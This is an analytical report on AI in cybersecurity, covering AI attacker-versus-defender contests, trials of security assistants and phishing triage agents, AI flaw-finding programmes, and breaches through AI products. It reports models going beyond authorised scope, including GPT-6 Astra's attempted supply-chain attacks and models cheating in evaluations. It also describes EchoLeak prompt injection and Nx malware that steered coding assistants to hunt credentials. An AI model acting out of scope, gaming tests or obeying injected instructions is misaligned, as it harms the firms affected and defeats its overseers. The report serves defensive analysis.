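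The paper reports that defenders cut attackers' success *to* between 0 and 55% of the undefended level. The team's second paper describes the same work as a reduction *by* 0 to 55%, which would be a much weaker result. The machine counts support the first version, since a fall from 16 machines to none is a 100% reduction.

The second study, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026), ran 20 contests between an Opus 4.6 attacker and an AI defender. In each contest, the attacker had instructions to imitate one of five state-backed hacking groups. The study used two test networks and two defending models, which works out to one contest for each combination of group, network and model. The defender had log monitoring and endpoint tools, and started 30 minutes before the attacker. Each contest lasted about six hours.

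The attacker won all ten contests on the enterprise range, taking between two and 12 machines each time, but none of the ten on the military range. The researchers counted a win if the attacker gained control of the Windows domain (the system that manages a network's accounts) or spread to at least three machines. By that standard, the defender in the first study would also have lost on the enterprise range, where it limited the damage but still lost six machines.

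The design of the military network probably explains much of the AI defenders' apparent success there. In the team's earlier work, an unopposed attacker needed about 48 hours to take the whole military range and about four to take the enterprise one. The new contests gave attackers five and a half hours. Balassone and colleagues report that the attackers ran out of workable routes and began scanning the same systems repeatedly. Every contest included a defender, so the study cannot separate the defender's effect from that of the network's design.

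In eight of the ten enterprise contests, the attacker took over Velociraptor, the defender's own tool for managing machines, and used it to send commands across the network. Nothing in the attacker's instructions about the hacking groups suggested this. Velociraptor is conventional software, but an intruder who takes over any tool with access to every machine gains that access too. One arrangement in the first study carries the same danger because it gave a single AI agent full control of all the machines.

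Neither team's outcome measure includes the harm a defender does to legitimate work. A defender that cut off every connection would get a perfect score on these test networks, but it would stop a real company from operating. The results may therefore make automatic response look better than it would prove in a firm's own use.

### Attacks that nobody requested

Ranges measure what a model can do when someone directs it to attack, but models can also go beyond their instructions. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post on a security vendor's blog, that GPT-6 Astra attempted supply-chain attacks on people who maintain open-source software during testing, and that independent tests found it had gone outside its permitted scope. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software before other people install it.

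OpenAI says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but Astra could still leave that scope at times. Strong controls at the edge of a firm's network would not help much against tampered software, because the firm receives it through a channel it trusts.

Cheating by the models also makes the range scores harder to interpret. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity evaluations by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Criminals would not follow the tests' rules either, so some of this cheating makes the tests more realistic. But a shortcut through the testing equipment would not exist in a company's network.

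### From a range score to a firm's risk

A firm's chance of a breach depends on how likely an intruder is to get in, how likely the intruder is to reach something valuable once inside, and how likely the firm is to stop the intruder first. The Last Ones and Zero Energy mainly measure the second.

Suppose a firm has a 20% chance this year that an AI agent gains a foothold. An unopposed agent would reach the firm's important systems 60% of the time, and the security team stops 70% of intrusions before that point. The chance of a serious breach is 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.30, or 3.6%. If a new model raises the middle figure to 100%, the risk rises to 6%. If the team then learns to stop 85% of intrusions, the risk falls to 3%, lower than before the new model arrived. (These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the three chances as independent. In practice a faster agent also leaves the team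 less time.)

A higher range score is a good reason for a firm to review its defences, but nobody can convert it into a breach probability without also knowing the chance that an attacker gets in and the chance that defenders stop the intrusion. AISI plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, which should give some evidence about the chance of getting in. The studies with AI defenders give early evidence about the chance of stopping an intruder, but their defenders were AI agents working alone, while most firms rely on a human team using AI tools.

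## Trials of AI assistants in security teams

Microsoft has run a series of trials of security staff working with AI, all on its own products. In the randomised trials, staff were given the tool at random, so any difference between the groups is probably due to the tool. Microsoft's researchers, and the academics who later studied analysts at work, measured speed, accuracy or how much of the AI's output people used. None recorded whether any firm suffered fewer breaches.

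### Security Copilot in 2023 and 2024

Security Copilot is Microsoft's language-model assistant for security staff. *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version on 149 novices in October 2023 and on 147 security professionals over the following winter. Everyone had Microsoft's standard security console, and half also had Copilot. Participants investigated a simulated ransomware intrusion and a simulated email fraud. They wrote a summary of an incident, then answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response.

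Professionals scored 9.74 out of 15 on the questions with Copilot and 9.07 without it, a 7% gain. Novices scored 35% higher with it. Edelman and colleagues estimated that, after adjusting for the difference in accuracy, professionals worked 23% faster with Copilot and novices 26% faster. Without that adjustment, novices with Copilot finished only about five minutes sooner, partly because many of those without it gave up. Novices with Copilot believed it had saved them 38 minutes.

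With Copilot, professionals improved significantly only on the questions about reading scripts. They were no more accurate at choosing a response, the task closest to stopping an intruder, and they were 26% slower. Microsoft attributes the slowdown to Copilot often taking more than 20 seconds to open, which matters on a short task.

The scores for written summaries overstate how much Copilot helped. Professionals who used it included 6.95 of 15 key facts on average, compared with 4.67 for those who didn't, but they could paste in Copilot's summary. A language model graded the summaries and wasn't told to look for unsupported claims, so invented details didn't lower the score. Novices also included more key facts than professionals, both with and without Copilot, so the score probably doesn't measure expertise.

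Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, found larger gains among 181 freelancers, who were 35% more accurate and 30% faster with Copilot. The freelancers troubleshot sign-ins and device settings, so the result provides little evidence about catching intruders.

### Resolution times in live operations

Microsoft's study of its customers' real incidents, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), compared 89 firms that had adopted Copilot with 88 similar firms that had not, across 95,522 incidents. In the third month after adoption, the average time to resolve an incident was 30.13% lower than expected from the comparison firms' record. That result was barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.0487), and the estimates for the first two months were not significant.

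Staff may need time to learn a new tool, which would explain the delay. But making three monthly estimates raises the odds that one is significant by chance, and a result with a p-value this close to the limit would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The firms also chose whether to adopt Copilot, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot show causation because of hidden differences between firms.

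In its marketing, Microsoft omits these cautions and says that organisations using Copilot "report" the 30% reduction, "enabling faster threat containment". The researchers measured how long incidents stayed open, not how long intruders stayed active. A team may contain an intruder hours before it closes the incident, or close the incident by mistake while the intruder is still inside.

*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), a later, larger study with 378 adopters, associated Copilot with 22.88% fewer alerts per incident and a 68.44% lower chance that staff would reopen a closed incident. Bono, Grana and colleagues call the results robust, although neither was significant at the 5% level in alternative checks they report. Both measures are also ambiguous. An incident may produce fewer alerts because analysts stopped the attack early or because the firm's incidents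 were minor, and staff may reopen fewer incidents because they handled them correctly the first time or because nobody looked again.

### An agent that sorts phishing reports

Many firms ask employees to report suspicious emails, and analysts then find the few that are malicious. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that does this sorting. He gave 167 outside security analysts 25 emails each. One group worked without AI, another saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and a third received the emails in the order the agent chose, without knowing AI was involved.

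Bono's main result is that the agent let analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure assumes that the agent never errs and that it closes every email it considers harmless without an analyst seeing it. The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the trial's sample. In Microsoft's larger internal tests, however, it caught about 80% of malicious emails, and about 80% of its malicious verdicts were right. At that accuracy, analysts would find about five times as many malicious emails per minute, or 3.1 times as many if a fifth of the emails are malicious. Most of the gain came from analysts skipping the emails that the agent had dismissed.

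The agent had made no errors in the sample, so Bono planted some. Each analyst who saw verdicts received one malicious email that the agent had supposedly judged harmless, and 46% accepted the wrong verdict. Among analysts without AI, 17% misjudged the same kind of email. This is strong evidence of over-reliance, because the participants were professionals with a financial reason to be accurate, and Bono had told them how often the agent was wrong. Wrongly labelling harmless emails as malicious did less harm. Analysts accepted 54% of these verdicts, while those without AI misjudged 48% of such emails, and the difference could be chance.

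Bono concludes that firms should let the agent close the emails it judges harmless, because analysts who check them mostly agree with it. But his own error rates are a fairly good reason to check them. The table applies those rates to 1,000 reported emails, 120 of them malicious, with an agent that correctly classifies 80% of the malicious emails and 80% of the harmless ones.

| Way of working | Emails people read | Malicious emails caught | Malicious emails missed | Harmless emails marked malicious |
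|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 1,000 | 95 | 25 | 311 |
| Agent closes what it judges harmless | 120 | 84 | 36 | 13 |
| People read everything and see the verdicts | 1,000 | 97 | 23 | 133 |

The agent removes nearly all the false alarms and most of the reading, but more phishing gets through. Of the 24 malicious emails that it dismisses, analysts would have caught about 13 even after seeing its wrong verdict. At these rates, the agent would have to catch about 90% of malicious emails for closing the emails it dismisses to do no harm. The uncertainty is large. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimated that detection fell by four percentage points, which could be chance. The trial was too small to show whether detection stayed within three points of unaided work, which is what he had set out to learn.

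As a compromise that takes less time, analysts could check a random sample of dismissed emails without seeing the agent's verdict, since analysts who saw no verdict missed far fewer of Bono's planted mistakes. The agent's real mistakes may be harder to spot, though, because an email that fools the agent may also fool people.

### Analysts in a working SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of an AI assistant in a university's security team. Two doctoral students worked in the team as analysts for 14 months and built the assistant, which looks up records about an alert and drafts a report. It ran on the university's own hardware and could read data but not change it. From late April 2026, experienced analysts could choose to use it, and the researchers examined the 108 tickets (individual cases) that six of them handled with it up to the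 end of July. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the work.

The analysts reused the assistant's text in 91% of their closing reports, but their verdict matched the assistant's in only 67%. In 34 cases they changed its recommended action to no action, and they never recommended a stronger one. In the seven cases of outright disagreement, the assistant had called the alert malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. Banstola and colleagues think that the assistant was clearly wrong in one of these and that the other six were arguable.

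Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study gives no false-alarm rate and cannot show whether the analysts were right to overrule the assistant. They were probably often right. In 15 cases, for example, the assistant was unsure about a service that hides where a connection leads, and the analysts knew that students there commonly use it. An intruder using the same service would benefit from the assumption that the user is a student.

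Analysts ran only three tickets through the assistant in the first four weeks. Use rose sharply after the researchers added automatic screenshots of the sources it had consulted. An analyst cannot tell a real search result from an invented one by reading the assistant's text, but the screenshots came directly from the source. In one case the assistant invented a suspicious web address, and an analyst caught the error by asking where the address had come from.

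Analysts sent a follow-up message in only 17 of the 108 cases. In 26 cases they deleted the assistant's stated doubts before filing, which makes the record look more certain to later readers. Near the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

The estimated time saving was 30–50% for the three heaviest users. One of them closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes and thought the work took about 15 minutes by hand. The comparison relies on the analysts' own guesses, and the novices in Microsoft's first trial overestimated their savings about sevenfold. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the assistant, and the people who evaluated the tool had built it.

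Other field evidence is mixed. The review *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes a ten-month study in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to OpenAI's GPT-4, mostly for help with understanding commands and with writing. Only some of them kept using it. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an AI tool that explained its verdicts but saw little use and did not make analysts more accurate. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people did a task once alone and once with a language model. With the model, they raised fewer false alarms when looking for phishing and missed fewer attacks when looking for intrusions.

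### Benchmarks and product tests

Benchmarks can check an AI's verdict against a known answer, which is rarely possible in a working SOC. *SIR-Bench* (2026) has 794 test cases based on 129 patterns from real incidents. To guard against "alert parroting", in which an agent restates the alert as if it had investigated it, the scoring assumes that nothing happened unless the agent finds evidence beyond the alert. On a simpler test, an agent could score well by declaring every alert an attack, because it would never miss a real one.

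Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark also makes each AI search for its own evidence. Neither benchmark includes the analyst who reads the verdict.

MITRE, an American non-profit, tests commercial detection products against staged attacks modelled on real hacking groups. It publishes the results without ranking the products. Eleven vendors took part in the 2025 round, for which MITRE changed the scoring to favour fewer, more useful alerts. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that its product achieved 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives.

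Perfect test scores are less impressive than they seem. *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, from Forrester, a firm that advises technology buyers, describes an earlier round in which vendors had a day after the detection tests to change their settings and try again, which a real attacker would not allow. The tests also started after the intruder had got in, so they did not measure whether a product prevents entry.

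The products have differed more in false alarms than in detection. After an earlier round based on ransomware and North Korean malware, MITRE's William Booth said that "some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates". In 2025, products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked legitimate activity in one test, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*. MITRE dropped another test, in which an intruder tampered with the system that verifies users' identities, because it was too hard to tell the attack from legitimate administration.

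### From faster triage to fewer breaches

Breaches are rare, so testing directly whether a tool prevents them would be expensive. If 10% of firms suffered a breach each year and a tool cut that to 7%, a randomised trial would need about 1,350 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Microsoft's largest field study had 378 adopters. Without such a trial, the argument that these tools reduce breaches depends on a series of steps, each of which can fail.

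*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) notes that analysts with too many alerts investigate only some of them, so real incidents go unnoticed. Suppose a team receives 1,000 alerts, one of them from a real attack, and reads them in random order. If an assistant lets the team read 600 alerts instead of 300, the chance that someone reads the real one rises from 30% to 60%. Analysts in the phishing trial recognised about 79% of malicious emails without AI and, by the calculation in the table, about 81% with the agent's verdicts. At those rates, the chance that the team reads the alert and recognises the attack rises from 24% to 49%.

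Misplaced trust matters much more when an attacker can make the AI reach the wrong verdict. Analysts caught only 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had labelled harmless, which would reduce the 49% chance to 32%. If the assistant closes such alerts by itself, the chance is zero. The alert counts are invented, and people may behave differently with other kinds of alert. Attackers have a strong incentive to find inputs that reliably fool a popular triage tool, since one such input would work against every firm that uses it.

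A correct verdict also has to lead to action. Hugging Face's system connected the signals of the intrusion into the company but did not page anyone. A 48-hour wait for approval would cancel any time saved in analysis. The university's analysts could close a ticket in minutes by writing a report, but someone else would have to contain a real intruder.

Attackers are speeding up too. CrowdStrike's breakout times for criminal intruders imply that defenders had about 19 minutes less in 2025 than a year earlier. The university analyst whose time fell from about 15 minutes to 7.6 saved roughly seven. Software could save more time by starting on alerts as soon as they arrive instead of leaving them in a queue, but neither Microsoft's trials nor the university study measured that wait.

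## AI that finds software flaws for defenders

The assistants in Microsoft's trials start work after an alert, when an intruder may already be inside. Tools that find and fix software flaws are meant to remove the way in before anyone uses it. They could therefore directly lower the probability of a breach, but they don't help a firm notice one.

### How a tool finds and fixes a flaw

A language model first reads the code and proposes a place where something could go wrong, such as a program copying more data than it has room for. The system then tries to build an input that triggers the suspected flaw. If the program crashes, developers can rerun that input as proof. If it doesn't, the flaw may not exist or may just be hard to trigger. Many systems also use fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes.

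Next, a model writes a patch. The system rebuilds the program, reruns the input that caused the crash, and runs the project's tests to see whether the patch broke anything else. If a check fails, the system sends the error to the model, which tries again.

A patch can pass automatic checks and still be wrong. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, gave two simple patching agents a set of flaws, each with a working proof. Of the patches that passed the automatic checks, human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected patches capped an endless loop instead of fixing its cause. Another stopped a crash in image software but made the colours at the edges wrong.

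### The AI Cyber Challenge

The flaws came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on 53 tasks built from real open-source projects. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand so that the models could not have seen them in training. Patches earned more points than proofs that a flaw existed, and inaccurate submissions lowered a team's score.

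Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Patches took 45 minutes on average. DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws, so older accounts give lower percentages. The 68% is a share of all planted flaws, although DARPA's corrected article describes it as a share of the flaws the teams identified. The teams patched 80% of the flaws they found.

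These results combine seven competing systems, and no firm would run all seven. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because its system kept running while the second- and third-placed systems stopped partway through. Zhang and colleagues also found that an ordinary fuzzer, under ideal conditions, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. They concluded that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

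DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with rewards for human researchers, which run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task success as a proof, a patch, a verdict on someone else's report, or a bundle linking them, so several teams could each score several successes from one flaw. Total spending was $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. That figure overstates what a single firm would pay, because the teams repeated one another's work, but $152 understates the cost of a finished repair.

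The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. DARPA then offered the finalists prize money for applying their systems to important software, and the finalists had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Who got the stronger models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release generally. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The model's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for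 its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined Project Glasswing in June, many of them in power, water and health care, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service the company began offering other firms in August, in which Mythos 5 scans an enterprise customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers cannot prompt the model during the scan, so a malicious customer cannot ask it for a working attack.

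Since October, Anthropic has also let vetted security staff apply for one of three levels of access with fewer restrictions. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the first level. If Hugging Face had been approved for such access beforehand, it might have avoided the refusals it received in July.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme began in May with three versions of its technology. The Hacker News (2026) lists them as GPT-5.5 with its usual safeguards, a version for verified defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for authorised attack exercises. Firms had to request a scan or contact OpenAI's sales team. In August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and two access tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). It also began supplying its models through security companies' own products (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted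 hands*, 2026). SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI has trusted-access arrangements with European Union institutions and six countries, including Australia, Germany and Japan.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The companies count different things, which makes their totals hard to compare.

| Work | Date | Found or suspected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing partners, mostly on their own software | May 2026 | Over 10,000 flaws rated high or critical | No total; Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox |
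| Anthropic's scan of open-source software | May 2026 | 23,019 candidates; 530 high or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 75 of the 530 |
| The same scan | November 2026 | 37,966 candidates | 217 |
| OpenAI's Codex Security, on customers' code | June 2026 | No total | Over 70,000 marked as fixed by people; over 500,000 judged fixed automatically |

Anthropic (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model produces, before anyone checks it. By May, reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 candidates that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 91% as real flaws but only 62% as high or critical, so the model tended to overstate their severity.

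Anthropic reported these results in a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), which put the average time to patch a high or critical flaw at two weeks. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slowest cases. The volunteers who maintain much open-source software were also dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

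Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using a weaker model than Mythos Preview. OpenAI's much larger totals also come from customers' code, but OpenAI compiled them itself, and they do not show how serious the flaws were.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, makes the sharpest criticism of Glasswing. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he compares the 217 fixes with the 37,966 findings, or 0.6%. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes. He writes that this "looks like a staggering failure".

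The 0.6% is too low to be a fair measure, because most candidates had never reached a maintainer who could fix them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives September figures that allow a fairer comparison: 202 fixes out of 2,096 findings reported to maintainers, or roughly one in ten. Anthropic's count of fixes is probably also too low. Garrity traced 442 published flaws to the company, more than twice the number it listed as fixed, and Anthropic had warned that it could miss patches released without a public notice.

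A backlog of unpatched flaws remains. In May, Anthropic said many more patches would arrive soon, because maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public. By November, more than five months later, 313 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by May would still have been open even if every fix on its list had gone to those flaws.

Garrity is less convincing about duplicates, which rose from two to 1,670 in two months. He sees them as evidence that other people found the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another Anthropic finding, so the increase mostly reflects bookkeeping. The glossary also counts duplicates, and flaws that maintainers decline to fix, as correct findings, which helps explain how the company's published accuracy rose to 94.2% over the same period.

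In October, Anthropic launched a scanner for open-source projects that agree to receive its reports without a human check first. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had not yet assessed the other nine. That is a far lower share than the 91% that reviewers confirmed in May, though curl is only one project and has its own definition of a security flaw. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic has sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports. In OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, by contrast, researchers check findings and merge duplicates before maintainers see them.

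A patch protects a firm only after the firm installs it. An Anthropic researcher reported a serious flaw in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and Linux developers fixed it in mid-October. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) says that Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, were still vulnerable on 31 October. One researcher had found about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and had seen someone apparently searching for them, but there was no sign of mass attacks.

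Some suppliers now sell faster fixes. IBM and Red Hat fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in common Java libraries and adapted the patches to the older versions that customers still run. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the companies did not name the libraries, and that firms outside the programme must wait for a public release. Until then, those firms cannot tell whether they are affected.

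### A head start, and for whom

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that defenders should get strong models before attackers do, and OpenAI says the window for this is narrowing. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Both companies profit from selling access to defenders, but the argument for a head start applies whichever company supplies the model.

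The length of the head start depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up. AISI estimates that the leading open models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap holds, counting from April, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. If maintainers used the full 90 days to fix a flaw found on the first day, firms would have one to four months to install the patch before an open model caught up.

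The gap may be longer for the hardest tasks. A later British and American test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, measured how far models could get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, one of the open models in AISI's estimate, but was far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 also helped with attacks without refusing.

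HaystackID warns in a newsletter that firms outside Glasswing could face a widening gap. About 200 organisations had joined by June, and Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. But outsiders benefit when a partner repairs software they also use. A small firm that runs Firefox gets Mozilla's 271 fixes by updating. Unless it pays for a scan, it gets no such help with software it wrote or with products from a supplier that has no access.

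Outsiders also get more patches to install. One release from Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, contained over five times as many as usual. Each published patch can show attackers where the flaw was, so a firm that takes weeks to update may be in more danger after a discovery than before it. The head start helps companies that can repair and update their own systems quickly much more than those that depend on volunteers or slow suppliers.

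### Fewer flaws and fewer breaches

The published results from these programmes include counts of findings, reports and patches, but no comparison of breach rates between firms that took part and similar firms that didn't. Organisations joined in stages, so researchers could compare early members with later ones. However, Anthropic chose the members for their importance, and attackers probably target them more than most organisations.

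The closest available measure is how many of the discovered flaws attackers went on to use. Garrity found that attackers had used two of the 442 flaws he traced to Anthropic, and he concludes that the company overstated the danger. But they may have used so few because the patches arrived in time. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing what attackers would have found on their own.

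One of Anthropic's examples does describe a prevented loss. Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email account. That example involved fraud detection rather than finding software flaws.

Repairs also prevent fewer attacks when a program has many flaws left. In October, OpenAI scanned the core of Linux with an unreleased model. Hackaday reports that the scan found 2,300 suspected flaws, and that OpenAI reproduced 1,700 and turned 948 into working exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. The scan cost about $1.2 million and took ten days, during which other people patched more than 100 other flaws of the same kind.

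In a hypothetical program with 100 usable flaws, an attacker finds five at random. If defenders fix 50 of the 100, the attacker still has at least one working flaw 97% of the time. Defenders would have to fix 87 to lower that chance to about 50%. Repairs help much more if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, which is plausible when they use similar models. There is little evidence on how often this happens, but maintainers independently found and patched one of the 18 real flaws that DARPA reported from its final.

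Many intruders don't need new flaws. Scanning for them would not have stopped the FortiGate attacker, who used passwords, or JADEPUFFER, which used an old flaw. It might have helped Hugging Face, where the agents got in through the company's own dataset system. Firms that write software and make it accessible to outsiders therefore have the most to gain from these tools. For others, faster patching and multi-factor authentication are probably better places to start, and Anthropic recommends both to defenders while the backlog lasts.

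## Breaches that came through AI tools and security software

Anyone who takes control of an AI tool, or steals its credentials, gets whatever access the firm has given it. In August 2025 intruders used the credentials of one AI product to copy data from other companies, several of which sell security software.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Companies use it to talk to potential buyers, and many connect it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connection relies on OAuth tokens, which are digital keys that let one program use another without anyone typing a password.

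Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole Drift's tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte. Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 August to at least 18 August the intruders copied large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce systems. They then searched it for passwords and cloud keys that might open other systems. The data included support cases, where customers sometimes paste credentials.

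Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. The first advice was that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk. On 28 August Google told all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially compromised, because the intruders had also read email in a very small number of Google accounts.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Trend Micro, a security vendor, later omitted the word "potentially" and wrote that the attack had affected an estimated 700 or more. Larsen and colleagues give no count of confirmed thefts.

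CRN's *5 Cybersecurity Vendors Impacted In Salesloft Drift Breach* lists Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud, Tanium and Zscaler among the confirmed victims, and Trend Micro adds Proofpoint and Tenable. All seven sell security products or services. Security software on their own machines had little chance of detecting the theft, because the data went from Salesforce's servers to the intruders through a connection the victims had approved.

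The agent's standing access made the theft possible. Drift needed access to customer records at any hour, so its tokens worked without a person logging in, and multi-factor authentication would not have stopped someone who held one. SpyCloud was no longer a Salesloft customer, but apparently nobody had deactivated its token. Okta, which sells login systems, was also a target. It avoided the theft partly because it accepted Salesforce connections only from approved internet addresses, so the stolen token did not work from anywhere else.

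The published accounts do not suggest that the intruders manipulated Drift's language model. The intruders could have done the same with tokens from a calendar or billing program. The case is therefore good evidence that adopting an AI product can give intruders a way in, but it is weak evidence on whether AI products are more dangerous than other connected software.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in how Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI office assistant, handled text. An attacker could plant text in material that Copilot would later read, and Copilot could then send private data out of the company without the user clicking on anything. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw, and Microsoft rated it critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

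Willison (2025) writes that similar flaws had already appeared in a dozen products. He traces them to what he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. An office assistant is most useful when it has all three, but removing any one prevents this kind of theft. The last is usually the easiest to restrict.

No attacker is known to have used EchoLeak. Microsoft said nobody had used it to get customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft has a commercial interest in saying so, but it runs the service, and only it has records of all its customers' use. The vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) includes an assessment by the US agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". It dates from 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public, so it covers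 little of what happened after disclosure. Aim had reported the flaw in January, and it stayed open for about five months after that.

### CrowdStrike's 90 organisations

In 2026 CrowdStrike announced that attackers had exploited "legitimate GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations" by injecting malicious prompts. Some press accounts recast these as security products. OODA Loop's article is headlined *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations*, although its text refers only to "legitimate AI tools".

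The AI tools in CrowdStrike's headline appear to have been coding assistants, not security tools. The matching passage in its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes an August 2025 attack on Nx, a set of packages that programmers use to build software. An attacker published malicious versions of the packages. When a programmer installed one, its code looked for an AI coding assistant on the machine, such as Claude or Gemini, and told it to help find credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike's staff responded at more than 90 customers that were running the malicious code. CrowdStrike does not explicitly link this passage to its headline, but the number and description match.

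A company that ran the code did not necessarily have its AI tool abused. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, used data on over a thousand victims and found that about half had an AI assistant of the kind the code looked for. The AI step succeeded in taking data in under a quarter of cases. At that rate, it would have worked at fewer than 23 of CrowdStrike's 90 customers, though the two groups may differ.

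The AI also added little to the harm. It picked out about 20,000 files, which contained fewer than 100 of the more than 2,000 working secrets exposed in the attack. Ordinary code collected most of the secrets directly. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and it refused more often after the attacker reworded them to mention security testing. Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because the assistant could read only the project folder by default.

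The larger harm came from how the attacker used the stolen credentials. Almost 90% of the leaked tokens for GitHub, where companies store code, still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the pages exposing them. In a second phase, someone used tokens like these to make over 6,700 private code repositories public. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority had not known they were affected. Much of the evidence was in employees' personal GitHub accounts, which company logs do not cover.

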